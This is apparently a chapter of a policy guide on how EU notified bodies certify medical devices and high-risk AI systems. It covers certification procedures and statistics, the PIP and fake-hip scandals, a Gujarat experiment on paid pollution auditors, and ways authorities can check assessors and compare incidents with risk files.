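An authority that borrows an expert still has to decide the case itself. Legislators can instead give the whole check to a notified body, which inspects the company, reads the file and decides whether the product may go on sale. The EU does this for most medical devices and, under the AI Act, for a small number of AI systems.

### Which medical software needs a notified body

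EU law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 in Annex VIII to the Medical Device Regulation classifies software by what people use its output for, regardless of whether it uses machine learning or a simple formula.

| What the software does | Class | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Informs diagnosis or treatment, and an error could cause death or irreversible harm | III | Yes |
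| Informs diagnosis or treatment, and an error could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| Monitors the body's processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | Yes |
| Anything else | I | Usually no |

Software that detects strokes on brain scans would probably be in class III, because a patient could die if it misses one. An app that calculates fertile days for couples trying to conceive would probably be in class I.

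Manufacturers of class I devices normally don't need a notified body unless the device is sold sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument. For these devices, the body examines only the sterility, the measuring function or the reuse, according to Team-NB, the notified bodies' association.

The class also affects the software's status under the AI Act. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if device law requires a notified body or the system has a use listed in Annex III. A manufacturer whose software is in class I can therefore avoid both the outside check and the Act's high-risk duties. Manufacturers have some influence over the class because it depends on the intended purpose, which they write.

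Stange and Julian (2026), in *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices*, report that the wording of the intended purpose often leads to long discussions. Stange is a senior executive at TÜV SÜD, a notified body. Notified bodies often find that the application, the instructions for use and the clinical evidence describe different purposes. For example, the evidence may cover only adults while the instructions allow use on children. A generalist can also compare these documents, and it would make sense for an authority to do so for some class I software, which no notified body reviews.

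### From application to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell the stroke software. Team-NB describes a procedure with these main steps:

1. **Quotation.** The company picks a notified body and describes the product, its sites and its suppliers. The body checks that the product is a medical device in the right class, and quotes a price.
2. **Application.** The company submits a signed application with its quality management documents and, for a class III device, the technical documentation. It must disclose earlier applications for the same device, including any that did not lead to a certificate.
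3. **Application review.** The body checks that the application is complete, that its own designation covers the product and that it has enough suitable staff. It then accepts or refuses the application.
4. **Contract.** Both sides sign a written agreement.
5. **Audit.** Auditors visit the company, and its suppliers if necessary, to examine the quality management system. This is the set of procedures by which the company designs, tests and corrects its products.
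6. **File review.** Specialists read the technical documentation. For the stroke software they might include a clinician, a statistician and a software expert. The company has to correct the faults they find.
7. **Decision.** Staff who took no part in the assessment check the reports, and the body issues or refuses a certificate. A certificate lasts at most five years.
8. **Surveillance.** The body audits the company at least once every 12 months and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. It also reviews incident reports and substantial changes to the product.

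The audit and the file review find different faults. Auditors can confirm that the company tests every new version and records complaints, but this doesn't prove that the software recognises strokes. The specialists who review the file can examine the evidence for that, but they work off-site and may not notice if staff ignore the written procedures. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the body reads only a sample of the files, so the audit is the main check for many products.

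The manufacturer pays for all of this, and the law requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees. A national authority designates each body after an assessment that involves experts from other European countries. Domestic and EU authorities then check the body every year, according to Stange and Julian.

The public authority sees the result of an assessment but little of the work behind it. The notified body enters certificates, refusals and withdrawn applications in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. An official can see there that a company withdrew its application, but has to ask for the documents to find out why.

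For a few devices, public experts take part before the notified body decides. The body sends its clinical assessment of a class III implant to an expert panel appointed by the Commission, and must take account of any opinion the panel gives. If a device contains a medicine, the body must consult a medicines authority, and it may not issue the certificate if the authority's opinion is unfavourable. Legislators kept this public veto for medicines, where public authorities already had experts.

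### How long certification takes

On behalf of the European Commission, the Austrian National Public Health Institute regularly surveys the notified bodies. Its twentieth survey covers the period up to 28 February 2026 and has data for all 53 bodies, although it reuses earlier figures for one. About 65 percent of medical device applications led to a signed contract within two months, and 18 percent took longer than three.

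The assessment itself takes much longer. Among bodies that had issued a certificate for a quality management system alone, 62 percent reported a typical time of 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate. When the certificate also covered a particular product, 51 percent reported 13 to 18 months, 31 percent reported 19 to 24 months, and 10 percent reported more than two years.

These are percentages of notified bodies, so a body with ten clients counts as much as one with a thousand. The times also include the months manufacturers spend supplying missing documents and correcting faults. Most bodies find that fewer than half their submissions arrive complete, so manufacturers probably cause a good part of the delay.

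### What the refusal rate means

By the end of February 2026, the 52 bodies designated for medical devices had received 31,902 applications, refused 989 of them and issued about 18,000 certificates. The refusals are 3.1 percent of the applications, but the reasons the bodies gave don't support counting each refusal as an unsafe design stopped.

| Stated reason for refusal | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
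| Product outside the body's designation | 156 | 30% |
| Incomplete application | 131 | 25% |
| Other | 109 | 21% |
| Product wrongly classified or wrongly presented as a device | 85 | 16% |
| Body lacked resources | 30 | 6% |
| Wrong assessment procedure | 13 | 2% |

Most of these reasons have nothing to do with safety. A company may have an excellent product and still be refused because it applied to a body that isn't designated for that type of product. Bodies mentioned unmet requirements and uncorrected faults only under "other", a category that also includes language differences and clients who stopped replying. The bodies gave 524 reasons in total, so at least 465 of the 989 refusals have no recorded reason.

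A notified body can also stop an unsafe design without refusing the application. Two bodies might each receive 100 applications, ten of them for unsafe devices. The first recognises eight of the ten, and six of those applicants correct their designs while two withdraw. The second recognises none and certifies all 100. Both would have a refusal rate of zero, although the first kept eight unsafe designs off the market. To tell them apart, an authority would need to know how many applicants withdrew and how many changed their product during the review. The Austrian National Public Health Institute includes withdrawn applications in its total but doesn't report them separately, and it doesn't count corrections.

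The 3 percent refusal rate also depends on which applications are counted. Nearly 10,000 were for changes to existing certificates, and many others were still pending. Only about 9,700 of the certificates were first-time ones. If each of those came from a single application and every refusal concerned a new certificate, the notified bodies refused about 9 percent of the new applications they had decided. Neither assumption is quite right, since one application can produce several certificates and some refusals may have concerned changes, but the calculation shows that the choice of denominator can triple the rate.

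Changes in how notified bodies count make trends hard to interpret. The survey counts refusals since each body's designation, so the total should never fall, but it fell from 1,157 in August 2025 to 918 in October because some bodies had changed their method. The total of signed contracts fell by almost 1,100 in the first two months of 2026, when one body changed how it counted. For laboratory tests, one body out of 19 accounted for 127 of the 145 refusals. An official who sees a jump in such figures should first check whether a single body caused it.

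### Withdrawn certificates and fewer assessors

A notified body can also withdraw a certificate. Team-NB reports that its members withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025, compared with 714 in 2024 and 337 in 2023. Some of the reasons, such as a negative assessment, uncorrected faults or an unsatisfactory unannounced audit, suggest a problem with the product or the company. Others are commercial or administrative, such as a company closing, stopping production, failing to pay or moving to another notified body, or a certificate ending with the EU's old device directives. Team-NB doesn't report how many withdrawals had each cause, so commercial and administrative reasons could account for most of the increase.

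The number of people doing this work fell in 2025. Team-NB's members reported the equivalent of 3,358 full-time employees in conformity assessment, 8 percent fewer than a year earlier, and 741 contractors, 21 percent fewer. Employee numbers fell for the first time in more than ten years, even though the association had two more designated members than in 2024.

Team-NB does not give a cause. The bodies may need fewer people, since total applications in the Austrian survey have grown slowly since the summer of 2025, though changes in how they are counted obscure the trend. The bodies may also be losing staff they want to keep. Half of them have no more than about 22 employees in conformity assessment, so losing one software specialist could leave a body unable to assess certain products.

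### Who assesses AI systems before sale

The AI Act uses notified bodies much less than device law does.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, policing and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometric systems that fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
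| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts | Whoever the product law requires |

Biometric systems here are those that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical features or try to recognise their emotions.

Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and plan for monitoring the product match that documentation.

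Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and reads the technical documentation. It can get full access to the data used to train and test the system and require more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable means have failed. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in their 2026 amendment that these powers also apply to AI in regulated products. A notified body can therefore test the claims in a file much more thoroughly than an official with a trial account can.

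The Act makes an exception for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. When such a system needs the Annex VII assessment, the market surveillance authority, which will often be the national data protection authority, must act as the notified body. This keeps a private company from judging police technology. But some data protection authorities have very few IT experts and may struggle with the assessment, which could require them to examine training data and perhaps a model's parameters.

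The Commission can extend Annex VII to hiring, credit and the other uses that now fall under internal control. Before doing so, it has to consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Systems under the AI Office

If a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises needs an outside assessment, the 2026 amendment makes the Office responsible for that assessment too. This will mostly concern biometric systems, because the Office's authority over providers that build on their own models doesn't cover AI in regulated products.

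The Commission must give the work to a designated notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the body directly. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. This weakens the usual commercial tie between the provider and the body, since the body has to satisfy the Commission to keep receiving the work. The arrangement would work better if the Commission collected the fees, so that no money passed directly from the provider to its assessor.

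### Which standards exist

Harmonised standards are technical rules that the European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

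In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. No other AI Act standard appears to have reached that stage by early December.

EN 18286 helps a notified body with the audit but much less with the technical file, because it covers how a company organises its work, not how accurate a stroke detector should be or how a developer should test for bias. Each notified body still has to choose its own criteria for those questions, and two bodies may choose differently. Team-NB expects the delay in standards to make assessments more complex.

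Missing standards also rule out self-assessment. A biometric provider may use internal control only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by following standards. The European Parliament and Council now require those manufacturers to also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements for the AI. A quality management standard alone isn't enough for either group.

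The people who write the standards decide much of what a notified body checks, so outsiders have an interest in how they write them. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Which bodies may assess AI

It is unclear whether any Member State had designated a notified body under the AI Act by early December 2026, and no public count could be found. A state first needs a notifying authority, and at least six states still lacked one in June. In May, Team-NB wrote that designation procedures could start only after further EU and national legislation, perhaps in early 2027.

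To fill the gap, the 2026 amendment lets some existing bodies start assessing AI without a separate designation under the AI Act. A body notified under the law on medical devices, toys, lifts or certain other products may assess the AI in those products if its notification included a check of its independence and its competence in AI. It must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. The amendment also allows a single application under both laws, where the product law provides for one.

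The legislators left some doubt about what happens after that date. The preamble describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only a deadline for applying. The high-risk duties for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, about six months after the deadline. If the preamble is right, a body that applied on the last day might have to stop assessing AI until it was designated, just when manufacturers needed certificates.

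The timetable is tight in any case. If assessments take the 13 to 18 months typical for medical devices, a manufacturer that wants a certificate by August 2028 has to sign a contract between February and July 2027. For biometric systems, where the duties begin on 2 December 2027, the latest signing date was the beginning of November 2026. The temporary arrangement covers only AI in regulated products, so makers of biometric systems cannot use it. AI assessments may be quicker, and systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. But a company with a new biometric system could need a notified body in December 2027 and find none available.

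Each designation will list the kinds of AI that the body may assess, using codes from a set of 22 that the amendment created. Eleven refer to product laws, three to types of biometric system and eight to technologies, such as systems that process images or are built on general-purpose models. A body that assesses the stroke software would need the codes for medical devices and image processing. An official can compare these codes with the product on a certificate in a few minutes. This shows whether the body is working outside its field, but not whether the person who read the file was competent.

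### Is delegation a good idea?

Notified bodies have far more people than the public authorities. Team-NB's members had the equivalent of about 4,100 full-time assessors in 2025, including contractors, roughly a hundred times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit. Their assessors generally have a degree in medicine or natural science and more than four years of professional experience, according to Stange and Julian. Manufacturers' fees pay for the assessors, so a country with a small budget can have thorough checks. Checking products before they go on sale also helps. Snap kept its chatbot on the market while the ICO questioned its risk assessment, whereas the maker of the stroke software can't sell it until the notified body is satisfied.

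But most of these people know about implants, sterilisation or electrical safety, not machine learning. Notified bodies will have to recruit AI specialists from the same small pool as regulators and AI companies. Notified bodies can probably pay more than a public authority, so the authority may end up with even fewer specialists.

The greatest weakness is that the manufacturer chooses and pays its assessor. A strict notified body risks losing clients to a lenient one. In 2025, 33 of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued fewer than 300 certificates under the current device laws, so losing a large client could hurt many of them. Applicants must disclose earlier applications, and people outside the assessment team must make the final decision. These rules make it harder to shop for a certificate, but they don't remove the body's interest in keeping its clients. The survey figures can't show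 how much this matters.

Delay is a more serious objection for AI than for most devices, though it harms patients whenever a good product waits an extra year for review. A hip implant may keep the same design for years, while a software company may want to replace its model every few months. About 30 percent of device applications already concern changes to existing certificates. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the AI Act reduces the problem by not requiring a new assessment for changes the provider described in the first one. But the notified body then has to judge changes that haven't happened yet, which is difficult even for an expert.

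Delegation can also stop an authority from developing its own skills. Officials who never read a technical file don't learn what a good one looks like, and they will struggle to judge whether a notified body has done its job. Other countries divide the work differently. In the United States, the FDA, a government agency, approves novel devices itself. In Japan, according to Stange and Julian, private bodies certify low-risk devices and a public agency approves the riskier ones. The Japanese model keeps public experts working on the hardest cases, but it requires a country to have those experts already.

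For an authority with no engineers, a notified body's assessment is usually better than a file that no outsider has read. The authority can limit the loss of skill by following a few assessments each year, asking the notified body for the first list of faults, the company's replies and the final report. A lawyer can see from these whether the company changed the product or only the documents, and whether any serious fault disappeared from the list without explanation. If several authorities published counts of these outcomes, they would begin to show how often a notified body's review makes a product safer, which the survey does not report.

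## Checking the notified bodies and other paid auditors

An authority that relies on a notified body to examine a file still needs to know whether the body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays, did so properly. The system failed badly in two European cases, and a field experiment in India tested a way to make paid auditors more honest.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants certified by the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had made implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Many thousands of women had received them.

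TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality management system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that TÜV Rheinland gave about ten days' warning of its inspections, which his staff used to hide the documents about the industrial gel and remove the containers. PIP's official papers described an approved gel, so reading them more carefully would not have exposed the fraud. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

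Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was not using the approved silicone. A bookkeeper could spot the problem if a company's sales would require 30 tonnes of approved gel but its invoices showed purchases of only 8. Officials can check some claims about AI in the same way. A company that reports a trial in which recruiters reviewed 500 applications should have work schedules or payment records for those recruiters.

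Two German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. The second considered regular announced visits enough as long as nobody suspected improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body (case C-219/15). The EU court ruled that the device directive then in force imposed no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records, but that a body with evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate can remain in force. It also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and that national law determines when a negligent body has to compensate them.

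This duty is weaker than it sounds, because a body that never looks at invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to act. The trade publication Medtech Insight reported that the judgment left it unclear whether unannounced audits were needed (*EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*).

National courts then disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The German Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021, eleven years after the silicone was discovered. Liability that takes so long to establish gives a notified body little reason to be careful, so a public authority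 can't rely on lawsuits as a substitute for checking.

### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant called the Changi TMH. They based it on a metal-on-metal hip that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. In the implant's file, they disclosed tests in which it produced potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. They presented the implant to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked what they would charge to certify it.

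The journal's announcement, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012), reports that the fake hip design passed as acceptable for use in patients. Only a few notified bodies would have insisted on a clinical study, and many could not specify what it should involve. An official at a Czech body told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. A Slovak body offered to "cross the line" and give advice, although EU law bans bodies from consulting for the companies they assess. Staff at a Hungarian body said that clients rarely, if ever, failed.

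The quoted prices ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. The most expensive offers may have included work that the cheapest left out, but even an official without technical training can see that an eighteenfold difference for the same product is a warning sign. The authority can ask the cheapest body how many hours it spends on a file and who does the work.

The investigation established that lenient bodies existed, but not that they were common. The announcement omits how the reporters chose the 14 bodies and how many of them accepted the design. Asking for a quotation is only the first step towards a certificate, and a body that sounds accommodating at that stage might still find the fault when its specialists read the whole file. Europe also had more than 70 notified bodies at the time. Even if only seven out of 70 had been lenient, a random draw of 14 would have included at least one of them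 about 81 percent of the time.

A public authority could turn the method into a proper measurement by sending the same file, with planted faults, to a random selection of bodies and following it through to their decisions. This would take weeks of assessors' scarce time, so the authority could do it only occasionally, and it would need a clear legal basis for deceiving the bodies.

### Joint assessments and unannounced audits

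Since 2013, after the PIP scandal, the EU has had experts from the Commission and other Member States join the national authority when it assesses a notified body. A national authority may hesitate to close a body that employs people in its own country, but foreign experts have less reason to hesitate. They also bring skills the authority may lack.

In September 2013 the Commission also recommended that notified bodies audit each manufacturer without warning at least once every three years. Two auditors were to spend at least a day on site, compare a recently made device with its technical documentation and trace its critical materials. These checks could have exposed PIP. The Medical Device Regulation later made unannounced audits compulsory, but only once every five years.

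That regulation also required every notified body to apply for designation again and undergo a joint assessment. The number of bodies fell from more than 70 in 2012 to 32 in the Austrian survey of October 2022, then rose to 52 by February 2026. The fall doesn't show how many bodies were too weak to qualify, because some merged or gave up the work for commercial reasons, British bodies lost their status when the UK left the EU, and many were still waiting for a decision in 2022. The joint teams' reports on individual bodies do not appear to be public.

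No study seems to link these reforms to safer devices. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), which accompanies a proposal to revise the device laws, reports that the current regulations have raised safety standards. Higher standards may prevent injuries, but they don't show that injuries have fallen. The paper estimates that companies and others report about 144,000 serious incidents with medical devices each year. A change in that number would be hard to interpret, because it also depends on how many devices people use and how diligently companies report.

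The joint teams visited different bodies at different times, so researchers could use the timing to test whether the assessments worked. If they did, recalls of newly certified devices should fall first among the clients of the bodies visited first. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### The experiment with pollution auditors

Much better evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years, alongside their experiment with random inspections. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

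The system's formal safeguards looked strong. Auditors worked in teams of four with relevant degrees and needed a new licence every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently saved money by skipping some measurements.

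The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew the auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough for the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges returned unannounced to take a random 20 percent of the readings again, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen, but not where.
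- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

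| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings within the legal limit in audits, compared with repeat measurements | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. In repeat measurements under the old system, 56 percent of all readings were within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85 percent. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80 percent, but a difference remained in the dust readings.

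Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The rules must therefore have changed how these firms behaved, so the difference between the systems can't be due only to more honest auditors volunteering for the new one.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This is a noticeable but moderate reduction, given how widely readings usually vary. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine. Water pollution fell, but the smaller change in air pollution could have been due to chance.

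The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Honest audits led the dirtiest plants to improve because the regulator was likely to penalize them, but the other plants had little reason to change. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

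Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when somebody repeats the measurements. Without any checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee or return it to the client. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change.

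The tentative estimates are costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but they depend on uncertain figures for the damage from pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time, auditors might have started to collude with the people who repeated their measurements.

### What an authority without engineers could copy

Most of the new system was administrative work.

| Part | What the authority has to do | Technical skill |
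|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Keep a list of qualified auditors and draw lots | None |
| Central payment | Collect money and pay a fixed fee | Little, mainly to set a fee that covers the work |
| Repeat measurements | Select cases at random and have someone test them again | High, but outside experts can supply it |
| Pay for accuracy | Compare two results and apply a formula | Little, once an expert has designed the formula |

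The colleges repeated the measurements, so the regulator's own staff didn't have to. An authority with only administrators could therefore run such a system if it could find and pay someone competent to do this work.

The Gujarat scheme would be harder to copy for AI. Auditors there measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so a large difference between two readings usually meant that one was wrong. An assessor of an AI system has to judge whether a fairness test was good enough, and two honest experts may disagree, as the legally trained markers in the AIReg-Bench study often did. If an authority paid assessors to agree with a second reader, the assessors might learn to guess that reader's opinion instead of reporting their own.

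Some parts of an AI assessment can be checked by repeating the measurement, much like a pollution reading. If a notified body reports that software misread 1 percent of a set of documents, another laboratory can run the same version on the same documents. Paying auditors for accuracy makes sense for results like these. For matters of judgement, a fixed fee and a written explanation of each disagreement would be safer.

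AI also has fewer suitable assessors. In the second year of Gujarat's audits, 34 audit firms took part, whereas a country may have only one notified body that can assess a particular kind of AI, which makes assigning assessors by lottery pointless. Pollution auditors need a day per visit, but the assessor of a complex product may need weeks to understand it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

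Finally, the common fund was money raised for the study, so the plants did not pay for their audits. A permanent scheme would need public money or a levy on companies. It would also need penalties, since plants had no reason to worry about an honest report unless the regulator acted on it.

### The proposal to check devices less often

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to revise the laws on medical devices and laboratory tests. It wants to replace several regular checks with checks "for cause", which a notified body makes when incident reports, significant changes or problems with a manufacturer's procedures give it a reason. The European Commission estimates these savings for manufacturers:

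| Check | Current rule | Proposal | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sampled files after certification | Every year | Only for cause | €1.1 billion |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only for cause | €63 million |
| Renewing certificates | At least every five years | No general time limit, but a lighter periodic review | €227 million |
| Ordinary audits of the company | Every year | Every two years for companies with a good record | €64 million |

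Together these savings make up more than 40 percent of the €3.3 billion a year that the Commission expects the whole proposal to save. The estimate for the largest saving is very uncertain. It assumes that reading one file costs €36,000 and that bodies would still do 20 percent of the present reviews for cause. Other assumptions in the same calculation give savings of about €0.5 billion to €1.9 billion. The paper puts the current cost of unannounced audits at €200 million in one place, but its detailed calculation gives about €126 million a year. The €63 million saving is half of the lower figure.

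There are good reasons for some of this. Assessors are scarce, and rereading an unchanged file for a device with a long safe record leaves them less time for newer products. Targeted visits also did more than random ones in the Gujarat inspection experiment. Notified bodies would keep the power to request any file at any time.

But a notified body makes a for-cause check only if it notices a reason to, and TÜV Rheinland noticed none at PIP in ten years. The German appeal court excused the announced visits for that reason. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that hides its problems well would have a clean record and could expect fewer checks. Unannounced audits are the check best suited to this kind of fraud, but the proposal would make them optional even for the highest-risk implants. That change accounts for only about 2 percent of the expected savings.

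Whether file sampling is worth its cost depends on how often it finds a serious fault. At €36,000 per file, each serious fault costs €3.6 million to find if 1 percent of the files have one, and €360,000 if 10 percent do, assuming the reviewer recognises every fault. The paper calculates the savings in fees but doesn't estimate how many faults the cancelled reviews would have found. Notified bodies could supply that number from their own reports, and legislators should ask for it before they decide.

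A compromise would be to keep a tenth of the present reviews and choose those files at random. This would cost about €140 million a year by the Commission's figures. It would preserve some chance of catching a careful fraud and let authorities estimate how many certified files are faulty.

The proposal would strengthen supervision of the bodies by having joint teams take part in monitoring each one at least every two years, instead of requiring a full reassessment every five. It would also put some software into a lower risk class if the risk lies mainly in the information it provides, so some medical AI might no longer need a notified body. Another clause would amend the list of product laws that determines how the AI Act applies to AI in medical devices.

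The European Parliament and the Council must agree on the proposal before any of it becomes law. In July 2026, Team-NB still described certification under the existing sampling rules.

### A procedure for checking the checkers

An authority can begin by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of the files that a notified body has certified. Device law already requires national authorities to review an appropriate number of the bodies' assessments, so they can choose at least some of these at random. The second reviewer should receive the version of each file that the body approved, without the body's report, and list any serious faults before comparing that list with the report.

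Suppose an expert rereads 20 files chosen at random from the several hundred that a notified body has certified, and finds a serious fault in three. The best estimate is that 15 percent of the body's files have such a fault, but with so few files reread, the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. At the Commission's price of €36,000 per file, rereading 20 would cost €720,000, which few small authorities could afford. A small authority can instead ask the expert to reread only the evidence for the most important safeguard, or share the cost with other countries that rely on the same body.

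The authority should also have a second expert read some of the same files independently. If the two experts disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the notified body, the cause may be unclear criteria rather than carelessness by the body. If both experts find a fault that the body missed, the authority can ask the body for its working notes and the hours it spent on the file.

Comparing the bodies' pass rates costs much less, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose one body passes 95 of 100 applicants and another passes 80. The first may be lenient, or it may have better clients. If the authority had assigned the applicants at random, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so the bodies would almost certainly be applying different standards. The authority could then reread files from both to find out whether the first is too lenient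 or the second too strict. Where companies choose their own assessor, a high pass rate is only a reason to reread more of that body's files.

An official can also look for results that cluster just within a limit, as the dust readings did in Gujarat. Such a cluster can be innocent, because a company may improve its product until it just passes and then stop. The repeat measurements ruled this out in Gujarat. An authority that sees the same pattern in reported error rates for AI systems should therefore have a few of the tests repeated before it accuses anyone.

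Changing who chooses and pays the assessor is the hardest part. EU device law lets manufacturers apply to a notified body of their choice, so a national authority cannot decide on its own to assign bodies by lottery. If legislators allowed this, the authority could draw from the bodies qualified for the product, keep the assignment for the life of the certificate, and collect a fixed fee from the manufacturer to pay the body. Companies would need a way to object to a body that works for a competitor or cannot start for a year.

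Rereading files is worthwhile even while manufacturers choose their own notified bodies, although a reputation for leniency will still attract business. In Gujarat, under the old system in which plants chose their own auditors, auditors who had recently had a pollution reading checked at one plant became more accurate at others. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that auditors respond when they learn that someone might check their work.

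The Commission has more freedom with the few high-risk systems for which the AI Office is responsible, because it appoints the notified body itself. If procurement rules allow, it could choose the body by lot and have a second body reread a share of the files.

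## Comparing the file with what happens after release

Once a product is on sale, people use it in more situations than any reviewer could think of. When something goes wrong, a regulator can compare the event with what the developer predicted. An official without technical training can do much of this, because the event shows which part of the file to check.

### Matching an incident to the risk assessment

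Suppose several hospitals now use the invented stroke software. One reports that the software missed a stroke because the patient had moved and the scan was blurred. The official first finds the version of the risk assessment that was current on that day, since the company may have revised it afterwards. It contains this entry:

| Item | What the company wrote |
|---|---|
| Risk | The software misses a stroke on a blurred scan |
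| Likelihood | At most 1 in 200 strokes |
| Safeguard | The software rejects scans that are too blurred to read |
| Remaining risk | Low |

The company foresaw the harm, so the regulator next checks how likely the company said it was. According to the hospitals' records, the software examined 600 patients with strokes in six months and missed nine strokes on blurred scans. At the predicted rate, it would have missed no more than about three. If the prediction were right, the chance of nine or more misses would be less than 0.5 percent, so the company was almost certainly too optimistic. A single miss would have proved little, because the company had predicted a few.

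The official then checks the safeguard. According to its log, the software accepted all nine scans. Someone without technical training can see from this that the safeguard failed, though an engineer may have to find out why.

The company should correct the product first, for example with a stricter filter, because changing the entry from "low" to "medium" does not fix the software. It should also warn the hospitals until they have the new version. Then it should revise the entry, using the 600 cases and a test of the new filter, and check every other entry that relies on the same filter.

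Other incidents lead to different corrections:

| What the official finds | Likely fault | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| No matching entry | The developer overlooked the risk or did not record it | A new entry, and a search for similar omissions |
| More incidents than predicted | The estimate was too low, or people use the product differently | A new estimate based on actual use |
| A safeguard that did not work | The evidence for it was weak | A repair and a new test |
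| About as many incidents as predicted | Possibly none | A fresh decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

The AI Act covers only known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards. An official who finds no entry in the file that matches an incident should therefore look for warnings from before it happened. An earlier customer complaint or a competitor's recall for the same problem would be good evidence that the developer should have known about the risk.

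### Recalls of AI medical devices

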